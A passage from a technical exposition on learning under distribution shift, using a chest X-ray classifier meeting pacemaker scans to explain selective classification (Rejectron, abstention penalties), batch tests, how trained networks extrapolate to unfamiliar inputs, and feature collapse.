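3. If it disagrees on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the deployment batch, reject every input on which the two disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

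Suppose the rules are linear in a list of measurements, including a pacemaker entry whose coefficient the training scans do not constrain. The deployment batch has 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a pacemaker, and $h$ finds effusion in 30 of those 100. Let $\epsilon$ be 2%. One rival is identical to $h$ except for a large positive pacemaker coefficient, so it diagnoses effusion in all 100. It disagrees with $h$ on 70 scans, or 7% of the batch, and Rejectron rejects them. A second rival has a large negative coefficient and disagrees with $h$ on the other 30 pacemaker scans, or 3% of the batch, so Rejectron rejects those too. If no other rival disagrees with $h$ on more than 20 of the 900 scans left, the algorithm stops. It has then rejected exactly the pacemaker scans without being told which measurement to check.

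In the proof, the true rule $f$ is one of the possible rivals because it also fits the training data. When the algorithm stops, no rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, so $f$ doesn't either. Each round removes more than $\epsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training scan because every rival agrees with $h$ on all of them. Given the limited VC dimension, it therefore also rejects few new scans from the first hospital.

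Ordinary training on an artificial dataset is enough to find a rival. The dataset contains each training scan $n+1$ times with the label that $h$ gives it, and each accepted deployment scan once with the opposite label. A mistake on one training scan adds $n+1$ errors, more than mistakes on all the deployment scans together, so the rule with the fewest errors agrees with $h$ on the training scans and disagrees with it on as many accepted deployment scans as possible.

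Which scans Rejectron rejects depends on $C$. If $C$ contained only rules that ignore pacemakers, no rule in $C$ would disagree with $h$ because of a pacemaker, so Rejectron would not reject a scan for showing one. That would be correct only if the true rule also ignores pacemakers.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron keeps $\text{err}_Q$ below $2\epsilon^*$ and $\text{rej}_P$ below $\epsilon^*$, where

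$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this allows up to 57% accepted errors and 29% false positives, rates too high to be useful to a hospital. A million scans from each hospital would reduce these to 6.8% and 3.4%. Better analysis could improve the constants but not the square root. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, error plus rejection must be at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas ordinary learning without a shift achieves roughly $d/n$. Imperfect labels weaken the guarantee further. If we know only that some rule in $C$ errs on at most 2% of scans at each hospital, no algorithm can guarantee that both rates stay below $\sqrt{0.02/8}=5\%$.

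### Putting a price on abstention

Kalai and Kanade assign a fixed penalty of $\alpha$ to each abstention and a penalty of 1 to each wrong prediction. The choice of $\alpha$ sets how many abstentions an avoided error is worth, which separate limits on errors and rejections leave open. If a hospital reviews each case on which its model abstains, then at $\alpha=0.1$ ten reviews carry the same total penalty as one wrong diagnosis.

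| Policy on pacemaker scans | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Diagnose, all correct | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 |
| Abstain | 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028 |
| Diagnose, all wrong | 0.018 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118 |

Abstaining gives a loss 0.01 higher than the best case and 0.09 lower than the worst. If the hospital knew the classifier's error rate on pacemaker scans, it would abstain only when that rate exceeded 10%.

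The table presumes that someone can recognise a pacemaker. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm needs no such help. It chooses a probability $a_i$ of abstaining on each deployment scan $x_i$ by solving

$$\min_{a\in[0,1]^n}\;\max_{g\in V}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\alpha\,a_i+(1-a_i)\,\mathbf 1[g(x_i)\neq h(x_i)]\Big),$$

where $V$ is the set of rules in $C$ that fit every training label. The inner maximum is the worst loss that the hospital could suffer given what the training data show, and computing it requires no deployment labels. In the batch of 1,000, diagnosing all the pacemaker scans risks 70 errors, a loss of 0.07, while abstaining on them costs 0.01. For the classifiers that call at most one image abnormal, the comparison comes out the other way. Abstaining on 1,000 different images costs 0.1, and diagnosing them all risks a single error, or 0.001.

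The expected loss is at most

$$\alpha\,|P-Q|_{TV}+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

With the earlier values of $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, and pacemakers in 10% of scans, the bound is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. The second term is the ordinary bound for learning without a shift. The total is far more useful than Rejectron's 57% and 29%. The method avoids the square root because it minimises loss on the deployment batch and sets no separate limit on rejections at the first hospital. It still assumes that some rule in $C$ labels every scan correctly, so the bound doesn't strictly cover a classifier whose 2% error comes from ambiguous images.

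An average loss also does not show which patients are most affected by abstention. Under this policy, every patient with a pacemaker waits for a radiologist. Kalai and Kanade warn against using abstention as an excuse for not collecting representative data.

### What a batch adds to a single input

Both algorithms use unlabelled deployment scans, and Goldwasser and colleagues show why a detector that examines one input at a time cannot replace the algorithms. Almost any classifier is wrong about some image that looks ordinary. If an adversary finds one and sends it 3,000 times, each copy still looks ordinary, and only the number of copies is suspicious. A new disease could cause a similar problem without an adversary if it produced many similar scans that each looked ordinary.

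Goldwasser and colleagues tested abstention on handwritten letters, using a training set of 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. One test set was half ordinary images and half near-copies of one misclassified image per letter, each with a single pixel changed slightly. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain from training data alone, misclassified the near-copies. It did much better when upper-case letters, each of which looks unfamiliar on its own, replaced the near-copies. It rejected 46% of that test set and had an error rate of 0.81%. Goldwasser and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to tell training images from deployment images, and rejected the images it scored as most typical of deployment. With a suitable threshold, this gave few errors and few false positives on both test sets.

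The same approach works when a feature becomes more or less common. Suppose 2% of training scans show the patient slightly rotated, but 30% of the second hospital's scans do. A fixed score computed from a single scan doesn't depend on which hospital the scan came from. But a batch of 1,000 scans from the second hospital would contain about 300 rotated ones instead of the expected 20. A classifier trained on equal numbers of scans from each hospital could learn that a rotated scan has a 94% chance of coming from the second, compared with 100% for a pacemaker scan.

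Differences between the hospitals' scans, such as rotation, may not cause errors. If the new scanner prints a label in the corner of every image, the second classifier can use that label to separate the hospitals perfectly, and a hospital that relied on this classifier would reject every scan. Rejectron avoids this only if $C$ excludes rules whose diagnosis depends on the label.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, require only one decision about the whole batch. Their algorithm either rejects the batch or accepts it and returns a classifier whose deployment error is at most $\epsilon$, with high probability. It must accept if the batch comes from the training distribution. A hospital could use this as a check before installation, but if the algorithm rejected the batch, the hospital would get no diagnoses for any patient in it.

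A test that accepts or rejects a whole batch of scans gives little information about individual scans. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. Suppose the test almost surely accepts $m$ training scans and almost surely rejects $m$ deployment scans. Replacing the training scans with deployment scans one at a time raises the probability of rejection from near 0 to near 1 in $m$ steps, so at least one swap raises it by about $1/m$. This yields a very weak detector for single scans. With a batch of 1,000, it might flag deployment scans only 0.1 percentage points more often than training scans.

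The paper then strengthens the weak detector by dividing the inputs into regions until, in each region, either the batch test accepts or nearly all the scans come from one hospital. Rejecting the regions that contain almost only deployment scans gives a PQ learner. PQ learning is therefore slower than testable learning by at most a polynomial factor when one assumes nothing about the training inputs.

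### Faster algorithms and their assumptions

Rejectron and the min-max method both need to find the rule in $C$ with the fewest errors on an arbitrary dataset. This is NP-hard even for disjunctions, rules of the form "effusion if any of these signs is present". Other algorithms might avoid that step, but the equivalence result implies that testable learning without assumptions on the training inputs is hard even for linear rules. An efficient algorithm for that task would solve the decades-old open problem of learning an unknown OR of ANDs from examples.

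Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove that linear rules become efficiently learnable if the algorithm can ask for labels on inputs of its choosing before deployment. For X-rays, this might mean asking radiologists to diagnose artificial images, and it isn't clear that their answers would be meaningful.

Most of the work instead assumes that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and still assumes nothing about the deployment inputs. The 2023 batch test compares moments, which are averages of products of up to $k$ measurements, and rejects the batch if any moment differs too much from its value in the training data. Otherwise the algorithm fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels. Comparing moments works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so two polynomials that nearly agree on the training data also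 nearly agree on a batch with matching moments. The true rule need not be a polynomial, but it must lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average in training. The proof extends beyond the training support because the rule must lie between them on every input, including pacemaker scans.

A test that requires moments to match can reject because of a tiny shift. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, remove outliers instead. Suppose one measurement, the brightness of the upper left chest, has mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and a pacemaker raises its mean to 6. If 10% of deployment scans show pacemakers, the average square of the measurement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (6² + 1) = 4.6, up from 1 in training. Rejecting scans with a value above 4 or below −4 removes about 98% of the pacemaker scans and fewer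 than one familiar scan in 10,000. The average square of the remaining scans is about 1.03. The algorithm searches all low-degree polynomials for a discrepancy of this kind, removes the extreme inputs, and repeats.

This gave the first PQ algorithms for several basic classes whose running time is not exponential in the number of measurements. It also gave batch tests that tolerate a total variation distance of order $\epsilon$, the permitted error. For linear rules with imperfect labels, the PQ algorithm still takes time $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^4)}$, where $d$ now counts measurements. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the exponent is around 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

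*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) presents a successor that checks for discrepancies separately among the inputs that the classifier labels positive and those it labels negative. This allows a weaker condition on the two enclosing polynomials, which limits their average gap rather than their average squared gap. For an OR of $s$ ANDs over uniformly random yes/no inputs, the exponent in the running time drops from about $\sqrt s$ to about $\log^2 s$. The method still needs training inputs on which low-degree polynomials rarely take extreme values, a condition that Gaussians satisfy.

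*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of decisions. In one example, a car that learned to drive on dry roads meets a blizzard. The algorithm has labelled demonstrations from dry roads and recordings of the expert driving in snow, but the recordings don't show the steering commands. The car follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small group of other fitting policies would act differently. A group of 19 is enough to ensure that the car would continue past its first departure from the expert on at most 5% of the recorded drives. This bound holds because, by symmetry, each of 20 policies drawn at random from the same pool is equally likely to be the first to depart, so a particular one departs before all the others at most 1 time in 20. The number 19 doesn't depend on the length of the drive or on how many policies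 fit the data.

### Why deep networks fall outside the guarantees

Rejectron uses an artificial dataset to train a second classifier that agrees with $h$ on training scans and disagrees with it on deployment scans. A large network can often memorise both sets of labels, even if the deployment scans contain nothing new, and Rejectron would then reject the whole batch. The bound is also uninformative for large networks. With a VC dimension of one million and 10,000 scans, $\epsilon^*$ is about 89, but the probability it bounds can never exceed 1.

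One could limit the rival by stopping its training early, or compare a few separately trained networks, as ensemble methods do. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds a batch test from classifiers trained to disagree. Such methods may work well, but many networks fit the training data, and success depends on which ones the training procedure finds. The theorems above don't cover that.

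The proofs also require finding the rule with the fewest errors, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. If training misses a rival, Rejectron stops too early and accepts scans that it should have rejected. Kalai and Kanade note that neural networks have been useful in this role in earlier work, though without theoretical guarantees. The letter experiment does not test the theorem, because it used a single classifier with a threshold instead of the full procedure.

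*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to closing the gap. It gives the first efficient batch tests for classes of neural networks, including a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and suitably bounded training inputs. For deeper networks, the bounds on running time grow quickly with depth. The algorithm returns a form of polynomial regression rather than a network trained in the usual way, and the theorem compares its error with that of the best networks in the class. A company that has already trained a deep network therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether to trust it. The error limit also includes the smallest combined loss that any one network in the class could achieve at both hospitals, which nobody can calculate without deployment labels.

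Scale is a further problem for images. An X-ray reduced to 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 measurements and about $2.6\times10^{17}$ moments up to degree four, and its pixels are far from Gaussian. A hospital could instead run a batch test on the network's learned features, which are far fewer. But if a scan with a pacemaker and a scan without one have the same representation, the test cannot distinguish them, however large the batch.

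## What a trained network predicts when a new feature appears

A classifier returns a diagnosis for every scan, even when its training data does not determine the answer. In those cases, the diagnosis depends on the classifier's starting weights, architecture and training procedure. A model with two inputs is enough to illustrate this.

### A weight that training never changes

Suppose a logistic regression predicts effusion with probability

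$$p=\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The input $x_1$ measures signs of fluid on the scan, and $x_2$ is the strength of a pacemaker signal, which is 0 in every training scan. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For a scan with label $y$ (1 for effusion, 0 for none) and predicted probability of effusion $p$, the gradient of the log-loss is $(p-y)x_1$ for $w_1$ and $(p-y)x_2$ for $w_2$. Since $x_2=0$ in every training scan, the gradient for $w_2$ is always 0 during training, and $w_2$ keeps its initial value, usually a small random number.

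Suppose training brings $w_1$ to 2. A scan with $x_1=1$ and no pacemaker gets a probability of 0.88. If the same scan also had a pacemaker, with $x_2=10$, the prediction would depend on the initial value of $w_2$.

| Initial $w_2$ | Probability of effusion with a pacemaker |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.88 |
| −0.3 | 0.27 |

Two developers could train this model on the same scans from different random starting weights and get opposite diagnoses for the same patient, even though their models give the same diagnosis for every scan from the first hospital. If the initial values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, about a quarter of such models would change this patient's diagnosis from effusion to no effusion.

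Weight decay can remove the problem. Decoupled weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, separately from the gradient. At 0.001 per step, 5,000 steps multiply $w_2$ by $0.999^{5000}\approx0.0067$, which reduces it from 0.3 to 0.002. The pacemaker then adds only 0.02 to the logit, and the prediction returns to 0.88. The decay also shrinks $w_1$, but gradient updates from the data keep raising it.

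This depends on how strong the decay is. Common software multiplies the decay setting by the learning rate, so a setting of 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001 removes only one part in 100,000 of the weight per step. After 5,000 steps, $w_2$ would still be 0.285, and the pacemaker would still raise the prediction to 0.99. Even when decay does shrink $w_2$ to near zero, the effect is the same as dropping the pacemaker input from the model.

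The same argument applies to patterns spread over many inputs. In a linear model, the gradient is a weighted sum of the training examples, so training cannot move the weights in any direction perpendicular to all of them. A real pacemaker is a less clear-cut case because the pixels that show it also show ribs and lung in other patients, so training has adjusted their weights. A label printed in a margin that was black in every training scan is a better example.

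### A variable that was constant in training

The scanner was also constant in training, but a nonzero constant behaves differently. Let $x_2$ now be 1 for the first hospital's scanner and −1 for the second's, and add a bias $b$ to the model. During training, the logit is always $w_1x_1+w_2+b$, so the data determine only the sum $w_2+b$. The gradient is $p-y$ for both $w_2$ and $b$, so they receive the same updates and their difference never changes.

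Suppose the data require the sum to be −1. For a scan with $x_1=1$ and $w_1=2$, the possible ways to split this sum all give the same prediction at the first hospital but different predictions at the second.

| Split of the −1 | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All in the bias | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Half in each | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| All in $w_2$ | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Gradient descent gives the even split if $w_2$ and $b$ start out equal. Weight decay on both gives the even split from any starting values, because it shrinks the difference between them. But many developers exempt biases from decay, in which case $w_2$ decays to zero and $b$ accounts for the whole −1. So whether the new scanner changes the diagnosis can depend on a routine training setting that may be unrelated to scanners.

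If the developer subtracts each input's training average during preprocessing, the input value for the first scanner becomes 0 and the value for the second becomes −2. The weight $w_2$ then gets no gradient, as in the pacemaker example.

### Minimum-degree solutions

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, ask which rule a network learns when part of the input space never appears in training and it fits the rest perfectly. Their inputs are lists of values that are each 1 or −1. If $x_k$ is always 1 in training and $f$ is the true rule, then every rule of the form

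$$f(x)+(1-x_k)\,\Delta(x)$$

fits the training data equally well, whatever the function $\Delta$.

Any rule on such inputs is a sum of terms, each a number times a product of some of the inputs. The degree of a term is the number of inputs in its product. Among the rules that fit the training data, the minimum-degree solution puts as little weight as possible on terms of the highest degree, then on terms of the next highest, and so on. If the true rule is $x_1x_2+x_1x_3x_4$ and $x_1$ is always 1 in training, the minimum-degree solution is $x_2+x_3x_4$. This solution doesn't contain $x_1$, so a network that learned it would treat the new scanner like the old one. If the true rule contains a term $c\,x_k$, such a network is off by $2c$ whenever $x_k=-1$.

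The idea also covers missing combinations, such as the child lying down. Let $x_1$ be 1 for adults and −1 for children, and let $x_2$ be 1 for standing and −1 for lying down. No training scan has both at −1, so $x_1x_2=x_1+x_2-1$ on the training data. The minimum-degree solution uses the sum instead of the product, so it adds the effect of being a child to the effect of lying down, with no interaction between them. That is often a reasonable guess. But if the true rule is the product, the correct output for the child lying down is 1, and the minimum-degree solution gives −3.

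Abbe and colleagues prove that training finds this solution in some simple models. One is the random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the output weights. With $d$ inputs, the fixed weights are typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so a term of degree $k$ has a squared coefficient of order $d^{-k}$ in each hidden unit. To build that term, the output weights need a squared norm of at least order $d^k$. Gradient descent from zero finds the fitting solution with the smallest norm, so when $d$ is large it fits the data with lower-degree terms where they can replace higher-degree ones. The proof requires many hidden units, a rule that depends on only a few of the inputs, and a suitable activation function. Squaring, for example, gives terms of degree one no advantage over terms of degree two.

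Linear networks with several layers reach the same solution in a different way. As in the logistic regression, the weights attached to a constant input receive the same updates as the first layer's biases. But if all weights start very small, the last layer's bias changes much faster than the other parameters and absorbs the constant before the first layer has changed much. The proofs cover two-layer networks, under a condition on the starting weights, and a simplified type of deeper network. For other deep linear networks, the claim is a conjecture supported by experiments.

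Experiments with nonlinear networks gave mixed results. The main experiments used 15 inputs and trained on every combination outside the missing region. Transformers learned rules very close to the minimum-degree solution when every position could draw on every other. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers learned a mixture that included part of the higher-degree rule, and large learning rates could increase that part.

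Some transformers departed much further from the minimum-degree solution. In one variant, each position could use only itself and earlier positions, and the network received no separate information about position. The true rule was $x_0x_1$, with $x_0$ fixed at 1 during training, and the network learned $0.45x_1+0.55x_0x_1$ on average. When $x_0$ becomes −1, the network's output is $-0.10x_1$, which is close to neither the true value, $-x_1$, nor the minimum-degree solution's prediction, $x_1$. When $x_1$ was fixed instead, the network learned almost exactly the minimum-degree solution, so the result depended on the fixed input's place in the sequence.

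Pixels take many values, and that weakens the theory further. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, give an example in which the correct output is always 1 and $x_1$ is always 1 in training. Nothing could be simpler than the constant rule 1. Yet when the other inputs take at least three values each, a random features model with activation $(1+z)^2$ approaches

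$$\tfrac25x_1+\tfrac35$$

as the numbers of hidden units and inputs grow. This is the split between weight and bias again, at 0.4 and 0.6. If $x_1$ changes to −1, the output falls from 1 to 0.2, although no training example gave any reason for it to change. A simulation with only 15 inputs and 1,024 hidden units came close to the same result.

Pushkin and colleagues recovered the minimum-degree solution for random features models by making the random weights extremely small, or by encoding each value as a point on a circle in the complex plane. Transformers given ordinary numbers learned the minimum-degree solution in some experiments and higher-degree solutions in others. These results don't ensure that an X-ray classifier will ignore a scanner change.

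### Predictions that move toward an average

Experiments on deep networks with realistic inputs have found a different pattern. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compares networks' predictions with the best constant prediction, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is the share of each class in the training data. If 60% of the first hospital's scans are healthy, 25% show pneumonia and 15% show effusion, the best constant prediction is those three percentages.

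Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight image and text datasets. The shifts included noise, blur, sketches in place of photographs, new kinds of animal within familiar classes, and skin images from another country. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier a test set was to distinguish, the closer the networks' predictions were to the best constant prediction.

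This held for three kinds of loss: cross-entropy for classes, squared error for predicted rewards, and a Gaussian likelihood for continuous quantities. The Gaussian networks output a mean and a standard deviation, and their predicted variance increased as the inputs became more unusual, so the pattern is not just every output shrinking toward zero.

The text evidence is weaker than the image evidence. It came from Amazon reviews by new users, and the experimenters kept only those the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident on inputs they get wrong, so this selection would move the average prediction toward the constant even without a shift. The image results don't have this problem, but they concern changes to the whole image or its main subject, and none isolates a small new object in an otherwise familiar picture.

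#### Why the predictions move

Each layer of a network multiplies its input $\phi(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the training inputs mostly lay in the few directions that $W$ amplifies. Noisy or rotated images lay less in those directions, so $W\phi(x)$ was smaller, especially in later layers. When $W\phi(x)$ is small, the biases dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set this term to zero at a late layer, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant prediction.

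Suppose the biases alone give the 60%, 25% and 15% above, and the signal from a scan adds some amount to the logit for effusion.

| Added to the effusion logit | Healthy | Effusion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 99% |
| 4 (a typical effusion scan) | 7% | 91% |
| 1 | 48% | 32% |
| 0 | 60% | 15% |

A new feature that weakens the signal moves the prediction down the table, while one that strengthens the signal moves it up and makes it more confident.

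The theoretical support covers simplified networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When such networks are deep and wide, gradient descent with very small steps tends to produce weight matrices that amplify almost exclusively one direction, so most unfamiliar signals shrink toward zero. A separate result for two-class problems shows that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (1 or −1) of the training points nearest the decision boundary. This bias approximates the best constant only if those points have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

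#### Where the pattern failed

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In one, they altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, and its predictions moved away from the best constant prediction. The altered images produced stronger signals at every layer, perhaps because the alteration aligned them with the network's weights.

The other exception is more relevant to a pacemaker. In networks that estimated people's ages from photographs, predictions moved toward the average when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when random pixels turned black or white. The predicted ages also rose as this speckle increased. The suggested explanation, still a hypothesis, is that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. That would explain why networks trained on the same faces reacted in opposite ways to blur, which removes texture, and speckle, which adds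 it.

#### Moving toward the average is not abstaining

A classifier that has fully reverted to the best constant prediction still gives a diagnosis. With the percentages above, it would call every scan healthy, so a hospital that recorded only the top diagnosis would see nothing unusual.

Kang and colleagues show how a different training target can make the same tendency lead to abstention. Their networks predict a reward for each action: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. At the hospital, the average reward for always answering "healthy" would be $0.6\times1-0.4\times4=-1$, so a network that reverted to average rewards would abstain. On four image datasets, networks trained this way abstained more often as the shift grew, while ordinary classifiers almost never did. The method can't help if a new feature strengthens a familiar signal, since the predicted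 rewards then move away from the average.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier arbitrarily confident in some class. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening.

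Logistic regression behaves the same way. With $w_1=2$, the probability of effusion is 0.88 at $x_1=1$ and 0.99995 at $x_1=5$, even if no training scan had $x_1$ above 1. Some classifiers avoid this. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

Image pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so the theorem, which relies on scaling an input up without limit, does not apply directly to images. In experiments, this limit offered only partial protection. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. After they clipped the pixel values back to the permitted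 range, each of their four ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. These images are strange, however, because at a factor of 8.1 about seven in eight pixel values end up at the maximum.

On real images of unfamiliar things, the same networks became less confident. The CIFAR-10 network's average top probability was 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.738 on photographs of classrooms. Kang and colleagues would predict a drop, but confidence stayed far above that of the best constant prediction, which would give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.10.

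#### When networks diverge and when they converge

The theory behind both results concerns ReLU networks, so the type of shift, rather than the activation function, can explain why they differ. Hein and colleagues scale up an input without changing its direction, while the theorems of Kang and colleagues limit the input's size and concern unfamiliar directions. Roughly, the signal that reaches the output depends on the input's size and how well it aligns with the weights. Making an image brighter can therefore strengthen the signal, while replacing its content with something unfamiliar can weaken it.

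In *Exactness at Inference*, a preprint from September 2026, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues report that a network's predictions outside its training range depend on its architecture. They trained small networks to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. A ReLU network continues in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge of the data. If that line is $6x-9$, it gives 27 at $x=6$, where the correct answer is 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Networks of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, kept growing in both directions. At $x=200$, one gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

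A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly if the true function is piecewise linear and the training data cover every point where its slope changes. For example, a network trained on $|x|$ over a range that included zero had almost no error outside that range.

Rocha and colleagues conclude from these and earlier results that outputs diverge in regression networks with no output limit or normalisation layers. They expect convergence elsewhere, because softmax probabilities can't exceed 1, normalisation limits the activations, and in high dimensions the output for an unfamiliar input depends on little more than the biases. They consider convergence more dangerous in one respect, since a plausible average is less likely to raise suspicion than an absurdly large number.

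This account fits the regression experiments better than it fits classifiers. A softmax probability cannot exceed 1, but Hein and colleagues proved that it can get arbitrarily close to 1 for a wrong class. The type of normalisation also matters. Layer normalisation limits the activations by rescaling them for each input. Batch normalisation sets no limit, because a deployed network normally applies it with fixed averages from training, which makes it another linear step.

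| Work | Networks | Change in the input | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and colleagues | Random features, linear networks, small transformers | A two-valued constant takes its other value | The change is mostly ignored |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Random features, transformers | A constant changes; inputs take many values | Sometimes an unwarranted change |
| Kang and colleagues | Deep image and text networks | Noise, blur, new styles and subtypes | Moves toward the training average |
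| Hein and colleagues | ReLU classifiers | All values multiplied by a large number | Near-certainty in one class |
| Rocha and colleagues | Small regression networks | One number leaves the training range | Keeps growing, or levels off with sigmoid units |

### What this means for a pacemaker

A pacemaker doesn't match any row of the table. It changes one patch of the image, its pixel values stay within the permitted range, and the rest of the scan may look familiar. The closest evidence comes from Anthony and Kamnitsas, who kept rulers and written annotations out of their medical training images.

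Two networks were no less confident on skin photographs with rulers than on familiar ones, which is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar objects generally push predictions toward the average. The largest softmax probability separated the two kinds of photographs with an AUROC of 0.493 for one network and 0.519 for the other, which is chance level. In two examples, the network was highly confident with the ruler visible, and covering the ruler changed the diagnosis. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that an artefact can resemble an intensity pattern that the network associates with a class. They also cite the theorem on ReLU networks, but it is a less convincing explanation here because adding a ruler is very different from multiplying every pixel by a large number.

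A pacemaker in the scan could lead to three main outcomes. First, the network may ignore it, either because its learned features hardly respond to it (a later section explains why) or because later layers discard the response. The diagnosis is then the one the rest of the scan supports. This is a case of benign novelty if the diagnosis is correct.

The pacemaker may also add arbitrary noise. The untouched weight in the logistic regression has an exact counterpart in a deep network. If a ReLU unit outputs 0 for every scan throughout training, the weights into and out of it receive no gradient. If a pacemaker then activates the unit, its output passes through weights that still have their random starting values, apart from any decay. This could shift the diagnosis in either direction.

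Finally, the network may treat the pacemaker as a familiar feature. Suppose it has learned to associate brightness with fluid, and it computes a logit for effusion of $2h-2$, where $h$ measures brightness across the chest. A healthy scan with $h=0$ gets a probability of 0.12. If a pacemaker raises $h$ by 1.5, the probability rises to 0.73. Weight decay will not remove this error, because recognising real effusions depends on the same weight. This may have happened with the radiograph described earlier, in which a model attended to a pacemaker's housing as if it were a lesion.

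The hospital could distinguish these possibilities by training five networks from different starting weights, covering the pacemaker in each scan, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did with rulers, and recording how the predictions change. If the networks ignore pacemakers, no prediction should change much. If the pacemaker's effect is arbitrary noise, the predictions should change in different directions. If the networks all misread the pacemaker in the same way, the predictions should change in the same direction, and all five networks could give the same wrong diagnosis because they have learned to associate brightness with fluid.

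## Why the learned representation may not register a new feature

A network can fail to respond to a pacemaker because responding to one never lowered its training loss. That loss depends on the predicted diagnoses, so gradient descent strengthens learned features that help separate healthy scans, pneumonia and effusion. A learned feature for pacemakers would have had the same value on all 10,000 training scans, so it couldn't have helped distinguish the diagnoses.

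Separating a few classes also takes very little information. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) puts the requirement at about $\log_2 k$ bits for $k$ classes, which is fewer than two bits for the three diagnoses. The last hidden layer of a common image network holds 512 numbers, so it has room for much more. Training neither rewards nor prevents using that room to record pacemakers. If the representation responds to a pacemaker at all, it does so through features learned for another purpose, such as finding the hard edges of ribs.

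Averaging can then dilute the by-product. In many image networks, each learned feature produces a map of responses across the image, and the representation keeps only the average of each map. On a map of 7 × 7 positions, a response of 10 at one position raises the average by 10/49, or about 0.2. If that average normally varies by 0.5 between familiar scans, the pacemaker's effect is too small to notice.

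### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives new inputs the same representation as familiar ones, or nearly the same. Let $f(x)$ be the representation of a scan with a pacemaker and $f(x')$ that of a scan without one. Then

$$f(x)=f(x')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s(f(x))=s(f(x'))$$

for every score $s$ that a detector could compute from the representation. A more sophisticated score can't fix this. The detector would need access to the image itself or to an earlier layer.

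Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give a two-dimensional example in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two round clusters of points, then gave it a grid of unrelated points from the surrounding space. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, which is enough to tell the two clusters apart. One point originally far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

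For the models they studied, the training objective actively encourages this. These models put a Gaussian process, a predictor whose confidence falls with distance from the training data, on top of a network's representation. Their objective includes a penalty that grows with the determinant of a matrix $K$ of similarities between training representations. For two training inputs with similarity $k$,

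$$\det K=\det\begin{pmatrix}1&k\\k&1\end{pmatrix}=1-k^2 .$$

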